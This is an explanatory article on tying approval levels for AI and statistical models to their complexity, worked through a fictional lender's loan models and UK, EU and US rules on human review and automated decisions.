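# Approval levels for AI systems based on model complexity and human review

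## What complexity-based approval is and why organisations use it

Complexity-based approval is an internal governance rule that requires more senior or more expert people to approve more complex AI models before staff may build or use them. Complexity here means the number of inputs, parameters (the numbers a model learns from data), interactions and steps involved in producing a model's output. The rule has its roots in bank supervision and data protection, where organisations already had to show that somebody competent had examined a model, or its decisions, and could object. Organisations use the rule because a model may become too complex for the staff who check its outputs to understand or dispute them, and they want a person with authority to notice this before the model goes into use.

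### A lender with three candidate systems

Consider a lender that wants software to help decide applications for personal loans. Its analysts offer three systems.

One is a logistic regression with 12 inputs, such as income, existing debt and recent missed payments. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the applicant will fail to repay:

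$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{12}x_{12})}}$$

The $x$ values are the applicant's details, and the $b$ values are weights that the software has fitted to past loans. There are only 13 weights, so an employee with a calculator can redo the sum and see how much each input raised or lowered the score.

Another candidate is a boosted-tree model with 500 trees and 300 inputs. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is income above £30,000? has the applicant moved house in the past year?) that ends in a number. The software builds the trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the model adds the 500 numbers to get a score. A single tree is easy to read, but the combined score is hard to interpret because the same input may appear in dozens of trees, raising the score in one combination of circumstances and lowering it in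 another.

The last candidate is a language model that reads bank statements. It is a neural network, often with billions of parameters, that its developer trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The lender would give it several months of an applicant's statements and ask for a summary and a recommendation. It has no fixed list of inputs, since any line on a statement might matter. It can also write reasons for its recommendation, but the same network generates those reasons, and there is no guarantee that they describe how it reached the recommendation.

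Suppose that in tests on old loans the boosted trees identify future defaulters better than the regression, and the language model detects warning signs that the other two cannot, such as a salary that stopped in March. The lender then has to choose between them, and four parties are involved. The approver is the person or committee with authority to allow a system into use. The validator examines the model, usually before first use, and must not have built it. The reviewer, here an underwriter, checks individual outputs once the system is running and may accept, change or reject them. The applicant is affected by the decision and may contest it, which means disputing it and having the lender look at it again.

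Suppose an applicant's credit file contains a missed payment that belongs to somebody else with the same name. With the regression, the underwriter sees that the missed payment lowered the score the most, asks about it, corrects it and recalculates. With the boosted trees, she can also correct the entry and run the model again, but only if she knows the entry is wrong, and the score gives her no reason to check that entry rather than any of the other 299. With the language model, she can read a bank statement herself, so she can catch a false summary fairly easily, perhaps more easily than a bad value among 300 columns. But she can't tell whether the mistake affected the recommendation.

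### The rule and its four premises

The lender might let its head of lending approve the regression, send the boosted trees to a committee of model specialists, and require the same committee plus a senior executive for the language model. Such a rule forbids nothing. It makes the more complex choice harder to take casually, and it rests on four premises:

1. Some models are much harder to follow than others.
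2. Reviewers who cannot follow a model challenge its outputs poorly.
3. Better performance does not always make up for that loss of challenge.
4. Someone with more authority or expertise should therefore decide whether to accept the loss.

Models differ in how hard they are to follow, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, bases much of its advice on this. A chapter of its AI guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, compares a short list of "if-then" rules for product eligibility with systems that learn patterns from data. When a customer challenges a decision made by the rules, a human reviewer should be able to find and correct any mistake fairly easily. Errors in a learned system may be hard to identify, understand or fix. The ICO gives two causes. The person may be an outlier whose circumstances barely appear in the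 training data, or a design choice may be at fault, as when developers sort ages into bands such as 20 to 39 and finer bands would have produced quite different predictions. An underwriter who sees only a score is unlikely to spot either problem.

The argument depends more on the claim that such reviewers are poor at challenging outputs. The ICO reasons that a reviewer who cannot meaningfully assess an output may start to agree with it routinely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this more likely. The lender's underwriters would then have no effect on its decisions. In the ICO's view, those decisions become in effect "solely automated", and UK data protection law sets stricter conditions for significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, argues that adding a person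 to the process does not by itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system. Both regulators are reasoning about risk, and whether reviewers do worse with models they cannot follow is a question for experiments.

The premise about performance is easy to overstate, and a little arithmetic with invented figures shows what it depends on. Say the regression gets 8% of applications wrong and the boosted trees get 6% wrong, so that 10,000 applications produce 800 and 600 errors. If underwriters catch half of the regression's errors but only a tenth of the boosted trees' errors, 400 mistakes survive under the simple model and 540 under the more accurate one. In general, the simpler model leaves fewer errors standing when

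$$e_s(1 - r_s) < e_c(1 - r_c)$$

where $e$ is a model's error rate, $r$ is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and the subscripts stand for simple and complex. With these figures, and a catch rate of one tenth for the boosted trees, the regression comes out ahead only if underwriters catch more than 32.5% of its errors. If they catch a tenth of the errors in both cases, the boosted trees win comfortably. The sum also treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that underwriters never overturn a correct output, which is generous to them. So the premise holds for some lenders and fails for others, and an approver who has no estimate of the catch rate is guessing.

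The error count also leaves out whether somebody can find out what went wrong in a particular case, which an applicant needs if the model has wrongly refused her, however good its average. The ICO warns that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to contest or review. It gives the example of a non-linear model with hundreds of features, much like the lender's boosted-tree model, where a person would struggle to know which variable to object to.

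### Why the decision moves upward

A lender chooses its model before an underwriter reviews her first application, and that choice determines how much she can see of how the model reaches its outputs. She can reject individual outputs, but she cannot make a model with 500 decision trees easier to understand. The approval stage is therefore when the lender has to weigh the gain in accuracy against underwriters' reduced ability to challenge the model. The analysts who built the model are badly placed to do this, since they understand it better than any underwriter will and naturally want to see it used.

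It is less clear that the decision should go to somebody more senior. The fourth premise refers to "authority or expertise", but the people with authority often lack the expertise. An executive can refuse a profitable system and answer for the refusal, yet may understand boosted trees no better than the underwriter does, while a specialist who can judge the model may have no power to stop it. The ICO asks for both, saying that senior management should sign off the intended use of any AI system and understand the risks well enough to provide real challenge. Requiring a more senior signature adds little except delay unless the evidence behind it also improves.

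Approving the language model does not make the underwriter any more able to dispute its recommendations. There are also losses that no approver may accept. In its summary of responses to its draft AI guidance, the ICO (2020) said it had come to regard "trade-offs" as a misleading term in data protection, because it could imply that an organisation may trade away one legal obligation for another. If the lender tells applicants that a person makes the decision, but that person cannot in practice challenge the model, a committee's approval does not make the statement true. The lender would have to change the model, give the underwriter better means of review, or treat the decision as automated and meet the conditions for automated decisions.

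### Where the idea came from

Bank supervisors supplied the first part of this approach. In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. They defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or that staff have misused, and they counted greater complexity among the things that increase it. Their guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis of a model by experts with the competence, independence and standing to get it changed. They meant specialists who examine the whole model, like the validator in the lender example, rather than an underwriter reviewing one application. SR 11-7 did not set approval levels by complexity. US regulators followed it with newer guidance in 2026.

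In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. Under Principle 7, an appropriate internal authority should approve the use of AI in decision-making. Firms decide which authority is appropriate, and the principle does not specify complexity as the test.

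The link between approval and complexity appears in the ICO's work. In 2019 Reuben Binns, then a research fellow at the regulator, and Valeria Gallo, a technology policy adviser there, began a series of posts towards a framework for auditing AI. In *Automated Decision Making*, Binns and Gallo asked when human review is meaningful enough that a decision no longer counts as solely automated. They said reviewers must have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and not just rubber-stamp it. For complex systems they named two further dangers. One is automation bias, and the other is lack of interpretability, where a person has difficulty following how a model reaches its outputs.

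The regulator turned this reasoning into a control the following year. The ICO's *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, a consultation draft dated 14 February 2020, ends its discussion of human oversight with example controls for the risk that an organisation wrongly classifies a system as not fully automated and so lacks meaningful oversight. One control is to set and document levels of approval authority for developing or using AI systems, above all "in relation to model complexity", so that human reviewers can interpret and challenge the outputs. Organisations should also keep evidence that the appropriate approval took place. The draft recommends documented approval levels for preventing discrimination and handling individual rights too, but doesn't mention complexity in those sections, so the ICO evidently linked approval to complexity because reviewers need to understand the outputs.

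That line sets no thresholds and does not define complexity. It also does not state outright that a more complex model needs a more senior approver, though it is hard to see what else levels "in relation to model complexity" would mean. Its aim differs slightly from the fourth premise. The ICO wanted approval to ensure that reviewers can interpret and challenge, so an approver should reject a model if reviewers cannot do this. Organisations that let an approver knowingly accept such a model are using the levels for a looser purpose.

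The line was an example in a draft. The corresponding chapter of the final guidance omits it and has no list of example controls. The ICO received 65 responses to the consultation, described them as generally positive, and gave no reason for dropping the lists. The final chapter keeps much of the substance. It tells organisations to set up a "robust, risk-based, and independent approval process" for each use of AI that processes personal data. The ICO adds that the people responsible for testing and final validation should be accountable for any negative impact on interpretability and on the effectiveness of human review.

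The ICO's current audit pages split the old advice across several headings. They remain online now that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force. *Human review* says reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions, and a manageable caseload. It also says organisations should log each override and the reasons for it, but it does not set approval levels by complexity. *Governance and accountability in AI* says organisations should have evidence that senior management has seen and signed off the risks of using AI, while a steering group or committee to oversee the systems is optional.

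The ICO's *Data protection by design* comes closest to the 2020 wording and uses the word "trade-offs" again. It lists accuracy against explainability as a trade-off to consider when designing a system, because more data points can make a model more accurate and harder for people to understand. The ICO expects sign-off of such decisions "at an appropriately senior level". It also wants senior sign-off, after a test of accuracy, for each step towards fuller automation. Under this guidance, a UK lender that picks the boosted trees over the regression should be able to show that somebody suitably senior accepted the loss of explainability. The lender can choose whether to use the model's complexity to decide how senior that person must be.

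## What makes a model hard to follow

A lender that ties model approval to complexity can measure complexity by counting a model's inputs, parameters, interactions and steps. Two people who count carefully should get the same answer. A model is opaque to a person who cannot see why it produced an output, so opacity varies from person to person.

Complexity is also easy to confuse with novelty, autonomy and capability, which worry approvers too. The lender's first logistic regression would be new to its staff but still simple. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person. A rule that automatically rejects applicants under 18 is fully autonomous but has only one step, while a language model with billions of parameters may be used only to draft summaries. A more complex model isn't always more capable, since on some loan books the boosted trees may predict no better than the regression.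 In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2024) described how banks rate the risk of their AI, and listed complexity separately from the AI's impact and the bank's reliance on it.

### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the training to read code or statistics. Machine learning at a useful scale also works in ways that don't match human reasoning, so even a trained person with full access may be unable to follow it.

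The lender could face all of these problems. If a supplier sells it a 12-input regression and won't reveal the weights, the model is simple but nobody at the lender can see how it works. If the lender builds the same regression itself, an underwriter who has never seen a logistic function may not understand it either, but a day's training could fix that. She couldn't follow a model made of 500 trees even with full disclosure and training. An approval rule based on complexity mainly addresses this last problem, so it would put the supplier's secret regression in its lowest tier.

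The same model can be clear to the analyst who built it but opaque to the underwriter and the applicant. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's argument that a model is interpretable only in relation to an audience, such as engineers, users or the people affected. If they are right, an analyst's assurance that a model is easy to follow is weak evidence that anyone else can follow it.

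### Following the whole model, its parts or its training

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three ways to follow a model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it can be proved to reach a unique solution.

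The lender's regression does well on all three. Nobody could work through the boosted trees in full, though anyone can read a single question in them. The parts are less clear than they look, because the number at the end of the 317th tree means little without the 316 before it. An underwriter cannot work through the whole language model or give a plain meaning to a typical weight, and its developer cannot prove in advance that the training method will succeed on a new problem. The training method matters least of the three to an underwriter reviewing one application, and is more a concern for the validator.

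Lipton doubted that whole families of models should be called interpretable. He argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees can all grow until they are less transparent than a compact neural network. Even readable weights can mislead; in his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

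### Counting the steps

A worked example shows what simulating the regression involves. The weights and the applicant are fictional.

| Input | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£10,000s) | 3.2 | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Existing debt (£1,000s) | 8 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Years in current job | 4 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Years at current address | 2 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
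| Amount requested (£1,000s) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Length of loan (years) | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Recent credit applications | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Age of oldest account (years) | 9 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Used overdraft last month (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Owns home (1 = yes) | 0 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 1.60. Adding the fixed weight $b_0$, here −3.60, gives −2.00, and the logistic function turns this into a probability of default:

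$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.00}} \approx 0.119$$

The applicant has an 11.9% chance of defaulting, according to the model. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, the total falls to −2.90 and the probability to 5.2%. The calculation takes 27 steps, including 12 multiplications, 12 additions and three operations to convert the total to a probability.

To compare the other systems, assume that each of the 500 trees is six questions deep, and that the language model has 7 billion parameters and reads statements of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a network needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

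| Measure | Regression | Boosted trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 12 | 300 | 5,000 tokens |
| Parameters | 13 | about 63,500 | 7 billion |
| Trees and depth | none | 500 trees, 6 deep | none |
| Inputs that can interact | none | up to 6 per tree | no fixed limit |
| Steps for one applicant | 27 | about 3,500 | about 70 trillion |
| Time by hand, at 5 seconds a step | 2 minutes | 5 hours | 11 million years |

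The number of inputs is the easiest measure of complexity to obtain, and it shows how many places a wrong entry could go unnoticed. But one input can be the output of another model, such as a credit score that a lender buys, and a model may barely use most of its inputs.

Parameter count alone is a poor basis for a lender's approval tiers. A decision tree 15 questions deep can have 32,768 end points, each with its own number, but scoring an applicant means answering only 15 questions. Lipton noted this gap between the size of a model and the work behind one prediction. A neural network with a few dozen parameters has far fewer than that tree but may be harder to follow. Going from 7 billion parameters to 14 billion could move a model into a higher approval tier without making any difference to an underwriter.

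Tree depth is a better guide for a single tree, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a comparison of models in which researchers capped depth to keep the trees simulatable. But depth can overstate complexity. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers generated random decision rules for tests on AI agents and found that some trees three levels deep depended on only one field, because both branches of a question ended in the same answer. They checked for this by measuring how accurately the best single-field rule could imitate each tree. A lender could run the same check with little effort.

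A model that combines many decision trees can be hard to explain even if each tree is small. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is for a computer to explain models that combine the votes of smaller ones. One question is whether a given set of inputs settles the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. A computer can answer this quickly for one tree. For a large collection of trees, even tiny ones, no efficient method exists under standard assumptions in computer science. With only a few trees, efficient methods exist for several kinds of explanation. These are worst-case results about computers, but they give a lender some reason to prefer 20 trees to 500 shallower ones.

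Interactions between inputs are harder to count. In the regression, a missed payment adds 0.90 to the total whatever the applicant's income, whereas the trees' 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs that might interact. Counting possible interactions can overstate the difficulty, because a model may use few of them. Even in the regression, the effect of a missed payment on the probability depends on the applicant's other inputs, because the logistic function is curved. The missed payment raises this applicant's probability by 6.7 percentage points but would raise a much safer applicant's by about one point.

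The Singapore regulator describes boosted-tree models as explainable because a bank can extract the relative importance of their inputs. This ranking is a post-hoc explanation and does not change any of the counts in the table.

### Measuring with people

The time a person needs to reproduce an output is the closest measure of what an approver wants to know, because it involves a person. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people online to run small models by hand, using worksheets that set out each multiplication and addition. The models had two to five inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right half the time. Among the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried, 77% got the right answer from a decision tree, 64% from a logistic regression and 60% from a tiny neural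 network. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer without giving people space to redo the calculation. Accuracy was 77% for the tree, 62% for the regression and 54% for the network, the last of which is statistically no better than guessing.

Underwriters would be more practised than these participants. Still, more than a third of the participants got a regression wrong even though it had at most five inputs, so a lender should not assume that its 12-input version is easy to follow.

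Slack and colleagues found that participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than about 100 operations, and that some people spent over 30 minutes on the neural network. This figure is a weak basis for a threshold because they tested no other kind of model at that size and could not tell whether the length or the type of model caused the failures. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as operations increased. They also counted each retrieval of a stored value as an operation, so 100 operations are not equivalent to 100 calculator steps. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that there is no agreed way to run such a test.

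Hand calculation may also be a stricter test than a reviewer needs, because people can often predict the output of a system they could not calculate by hand. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed sorted by one of 25 undisclosed algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a concept that came readily to mind, held together as a single idea, and meant the same to the person as to the algorithm. When any of these conditions failed, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Participants could predict a ranking by writing quality, which a large language model had scored, but not a ranking by the share of punctuation marks that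 were commas, which is trivial to calculate.

This is the best recent evidence that an algorithm's computational complexity can differ from how hard people find it to follow. The researchers created some of that gap themselves by adding random noise, which nobody could predict, to make several algorithms fail the third condition. The participants were also US crowd workers looking at political posts. More seriously for a lender, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of rankings correctly while holding a largely or wholly mistaken idea of the algorithm. Many of those who saw a feed sorted by likes attributed the order to retweets or views, which tend to rise with likes. An underwriter could similarly learn to predict most of the language model's recommendations but be wrong about an unusual applicant for whom the pattern doesn't hold.

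How a model's logic is presented also affects how easily people follow it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people weights, decision-tree rules, or both to describe a small neural network with six inputs. Weights helped more with wine quality, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and rules helped more with classifying mushrooms. So there is no fixed order of model types from easy to hard. In both cases, people were worse at finding a change that would reverse a result than at predicting the result. An applicant who has been refused usually wants to know what would reverse the decision.

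*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) found that layout had a separate effect when 73 people chose between solutions to an optimisation problem. Greater visual complexity deterred them at least as much as the other two kinds of complexity measured. But the study recorded people's preferences, which are weaker evidence than a test of their understanding.

### Hard cases

Suppose the lender replaces its regression with a linear model that has 3,000 engineered inputs, such as the ratio of one week's average balance to another's. The model is still simple by type, but a hand calculation would take about 6,000 steps, or over eight hours, longer than for the boosted trees. Many of the inputs would mean nothing to an underwriter, and overlapping inputs could make individual weights misleading, as in Lipton's vaccination example. The model is complex by the definition used here, so a policy that assigns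 every linear model to the lowest tier would misclassify it.

A short rule list can be easy to follow even if nobody can justify it. Suppose a lender has inherited a rule that refuses anyone whose bank account is less than seven months old, and no one remembers why. The rule has low complexity and, once disclosed, little opacity, because everyone can see what caused the refusal. Complexity tiers won't catch the missing justification, though an underwriter or applicant can at least name the rule they object to. The list does have to stay short. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a very large number of simple rules would stop a person working out the decision by thought alone.

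A small neural network inside a simple workflow can be easier to review than its complexity suggests. For example, a network might read the net pay from a photographed payslip and pass the figure to a rule that compares it with the applicant's declared income. The network might have 100,000 parameters, more than the boosted trees. But the underwriter can check the figure against the payslip and correct it without following how the network produced it. The lender should record both that the network is complex and that a reviewer can check its output directly.

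The complexity of a chain of simple models is the easiest to underrate. The lender might use one regression to estimate income from bank transactions and another to estimate spending. A third would use both estimates to rate affordability, and a fourth would use that rating to predict default. With 12 inputs each, the chain takes 108 steps, or nine minutes by hand. The arithmetic is manageable, but the underwriter would see a misread salary only as a slightly poor affordability rating. If the lender puts a cut-off between two of the models, a difference of £1 in estimated income could change the result. Bassan and colleagues found that some explanations become hard to compute once a system combines just two linear models. They studied models that vote, not chains, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to judge a system by its parts. A lender that rates each regression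 separately would put all four in its lowest tier, so it needs to count inputs and steps across the whole chain.

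## What a person needs in order to challenge an output

The number of steps in a model matters to an approver because somebody will later have to challenge its output. At the lender, this may be an underwriter questioning one score, specialists criticising the whole model, or an applicant disputing a refusal. Each kind of challenge requires different knowledge and can change different things, although people call all of them "human oversight".

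### One refused loan

If the lender refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, the applicant to whom the regression gave an 11.9% chance would be refused because of a single missed payment. Without it, her figure would be 5.2%.

If a payment in an applicant's credit file belongs to somebody else with the same name, an underwriter can correct the entry and approve the loan. To do so, she needs the credit file, some indication of which entries affected the output, and something to compare the file with, such as the applicant's past addresses. Her authority covers only this application, so the next person with a common name may have the same problem.

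Suppose instead that the missed payment is the applicant's own, but the model's weight for it, 0.90, is too high. Perhaps the analysts fitted the model to loans from a recession, when one missed payment was a worse sign than it is now. The underwriter can't see that from one file. Specialists would need the training data, the results since launch and a good knowledge of statistics to compare predicted with actual defaults over thousands of loans. They can get the weight changed or the model withdrawn. With a weight of 0.45, this applicant's figure would be 7.9% and she would qualify. But correcting the model doesn't reopen her case unless somebody reruns old applications.

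The data and the weight may also both be right. The applicant might have missed the payment because she was in hospital, and at the start only she knows this. To use that fact, she has to learn that the lender counted the missed payment against her and that this determined the outcome. The other weights would be of little use to her. She can then send evidence and require somebody to review the decision, though the lender still has the final say.

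A lender cannot substitute one kind of challenge for another, because even good specialists won't find out about the hospital and even a diligent underwriter won't discover the recession. Specialists and underwriters do help each other, though. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 with two other US bank regulators, encourages banks to use feedback from the people who work with a model. If one credit file in 200 contains a stranger's debts, an underwriter who handles 40 applications a day sees about one a week and may assume each is an isolated mistake. With a log of every underwriter's corrections, the specialists would see that the name matching is at fault.

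### The conditions for real review

An underwriter can review an output properly only if she has relevant information, competence, time, independence, authority to overrule the model, and no reason to fear a penalty for doing so. The ICO's audit advice, described earlier, covers most of this list. The condition about penalties goes back to Binns and Gallo's 2019 work. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises their advice that reviewers should feel confident they won't be punished for overriding the model.

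The US definition of effective challenge is shorter. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and other regulators ask for expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence.

| Condition | For an underwriter reviewing an application | For specialists, under the US definition |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | The applicant's file, the inputs that moved the score and the model's known weaknesses | Not in the definition |
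| Competence | Experience of lending and training on the system | Expertise to criticise the model objectively |
| Time | Enough minutes per case to read the file | Not in the definition |
| Independence | No stake in agreeing with the score | Enough distance to stay objective |
| Authority | Power to change this decision | Standing and influence to get any change made |
| No penalty | No loss of pay, rating or goodwill for disagreeing | Not in the definition |

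The gaps probably reflect the difference between the jobs. Specialists may spend weeks on a model and can ask for more documents, whereas an underwriter has a few minutes and only the information on her screen. Specialists also need to be independent of the analysts who built the model. An underwriter may never meet those analysts, and a target for how many applications she completes is a bigger threat to her judgement.

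Even a small penalty can discourage an underwriter from challenging the model. If the lender asks her for written reasons only when she disagrees with it, agreeing is always quicker. The ICO wants organisations to log overrides with reasons, which is sensible but creates this imbalance. The lender could reduce it by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

### Which conditions complexity damages

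Complexity reduces a reviewer's information and competence more than the other things she needs. The underwriter can read the applicant's file however complex the model is, but with the boosted trees she can't see how the file led to the score. Training alone can't fix this, though a post-hoc explanation may show her part of the connection.

A more complex model also takes longer to check. If checking an input against its source takes ten seconds, the regression's 12 inputs take two minutes and the boosted trees' 300 take 50 minutes. An underwriter who handles 40 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each, enough to check 67 inputs if she does nothing else. An accurate ranking of the inputs by importance would help her decide which to check first.

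The lender can give her the same formal authority to overrule the language model as the regression, and can promise not to penalise her in either case, but the authority is harder to use with the language model. Any manager will accept "the missed payment isn't hers" as a reason for an override, but "the score looks too high" is a much weaker reason, especially if the lender's own tests show that the model is usually right.

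Specialists cope better with complex models because they don't have to follow every step. The Federal Reserve accepts that, for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. Specialists can also compare predictions with what borrowers later did. For them, complexity may be a greater threat to independence, if only the builders understand the model well enough to criticise it.

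An approver should therefore ask about each condition separately. The lender can give reviewers more time by cutting caseloads, but it needs better tools or a different model to restore the link between file and score.

### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

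Human review cannot be a token gesture. In an earlier post, the ICO quoted the European data protection authorities' standard, under which the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The reviewer has to understand the case well enough to decide it herself, but the standard doesn't require her to understand how the model works. An experienced underwriter can reach her own decision by assessing the application afresh. Reassessing every application would take much of the time that the lender bought the model to save.

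The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's credit scores but left each loan decision to the lender. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* explains that a court in Wiesbaden asked whether Article 22 covers a score on which a lender relies heavily. The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when an employee of the lender reviews the score before refusing a loan.

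The SCHUFA test depends on how heavily lenders rely on a score, not on how complex the score is. It could cover a 12-input score that lenders always follow but not a far more complex one that they often reject. The ruling also does not specify what a reviewer must understand. In practice, however, an underwriter who has no way to question a score is likely to draw strongly on it.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a person may learn about an automated decision that affects them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The CJEU held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand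 which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The agency must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the authority or court, which then decides how much of it she may see.

Under this ruling the applicant has to understand only the reasons, but the reasons must be true, so somebody at the lender must understand the model well enough to give them. With the regression, the lender can easily tell her that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. Sending her all 13 weights would be a worse explanation, even though the model is simple. The lender can test the same change on the boosted trees, so this kind of explanation also works for fairly complex models, though the right change is harder to find if the result depended on two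 entries together. The language model's own written reasons would probably not satisfy the ruling, because they may not describe what it did.

A person reviewing an output needs the authority to change it, as a recent fine shows. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the regulator's view was that human review needed to be able to change the outcome, and Uber's could not. Uber has appealed. A rule that removes drivers with low ratings can be simple, so using a simple model does not by itself make human review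 meaningful.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the EU's member states that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. Member states have since agreed a negotiating position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

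### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

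An underwriter would therefore have to understand the output and know where the model is unreliable, for example with people who have short credit histories, but she wouldn't have to follow the model's trees. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes a more basic objection from Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people can't perform the oversight expected of them and that requiring it lends legitimacy to faulty systems. Green wanted institutions to take the main responsibility instead. If experiments show that he is right about reviewers, that would strengthen the case for relying on a demanding approval stage rather than on trained underwriters.

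Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets the affected person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, so she needs to understand only the reasons for the decision. The article applies where other EU law doesn't already give her this right. It therefore matters most when an underwriter really made the decision with the model's help, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

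The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) dates the adoption of the amending law to 29 June 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 apply to credit scoring from the earlier date, so lenders have until then to prepare. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether an applicant can use it before December 2027.

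### The UK test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

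The new law is more permissive. A lender can generally automate significant decisions if it tells applicants about the decisions, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. A bank statement may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union, so the lender's language model could fall under those limits even if nobody intended it to use that data.

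Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London Councils, explains that human review matters at two points. Review before a decision determines whether the decision is solely automated, and review afterwards is one of the safeguards for solely automated decisions. The ICO calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention".

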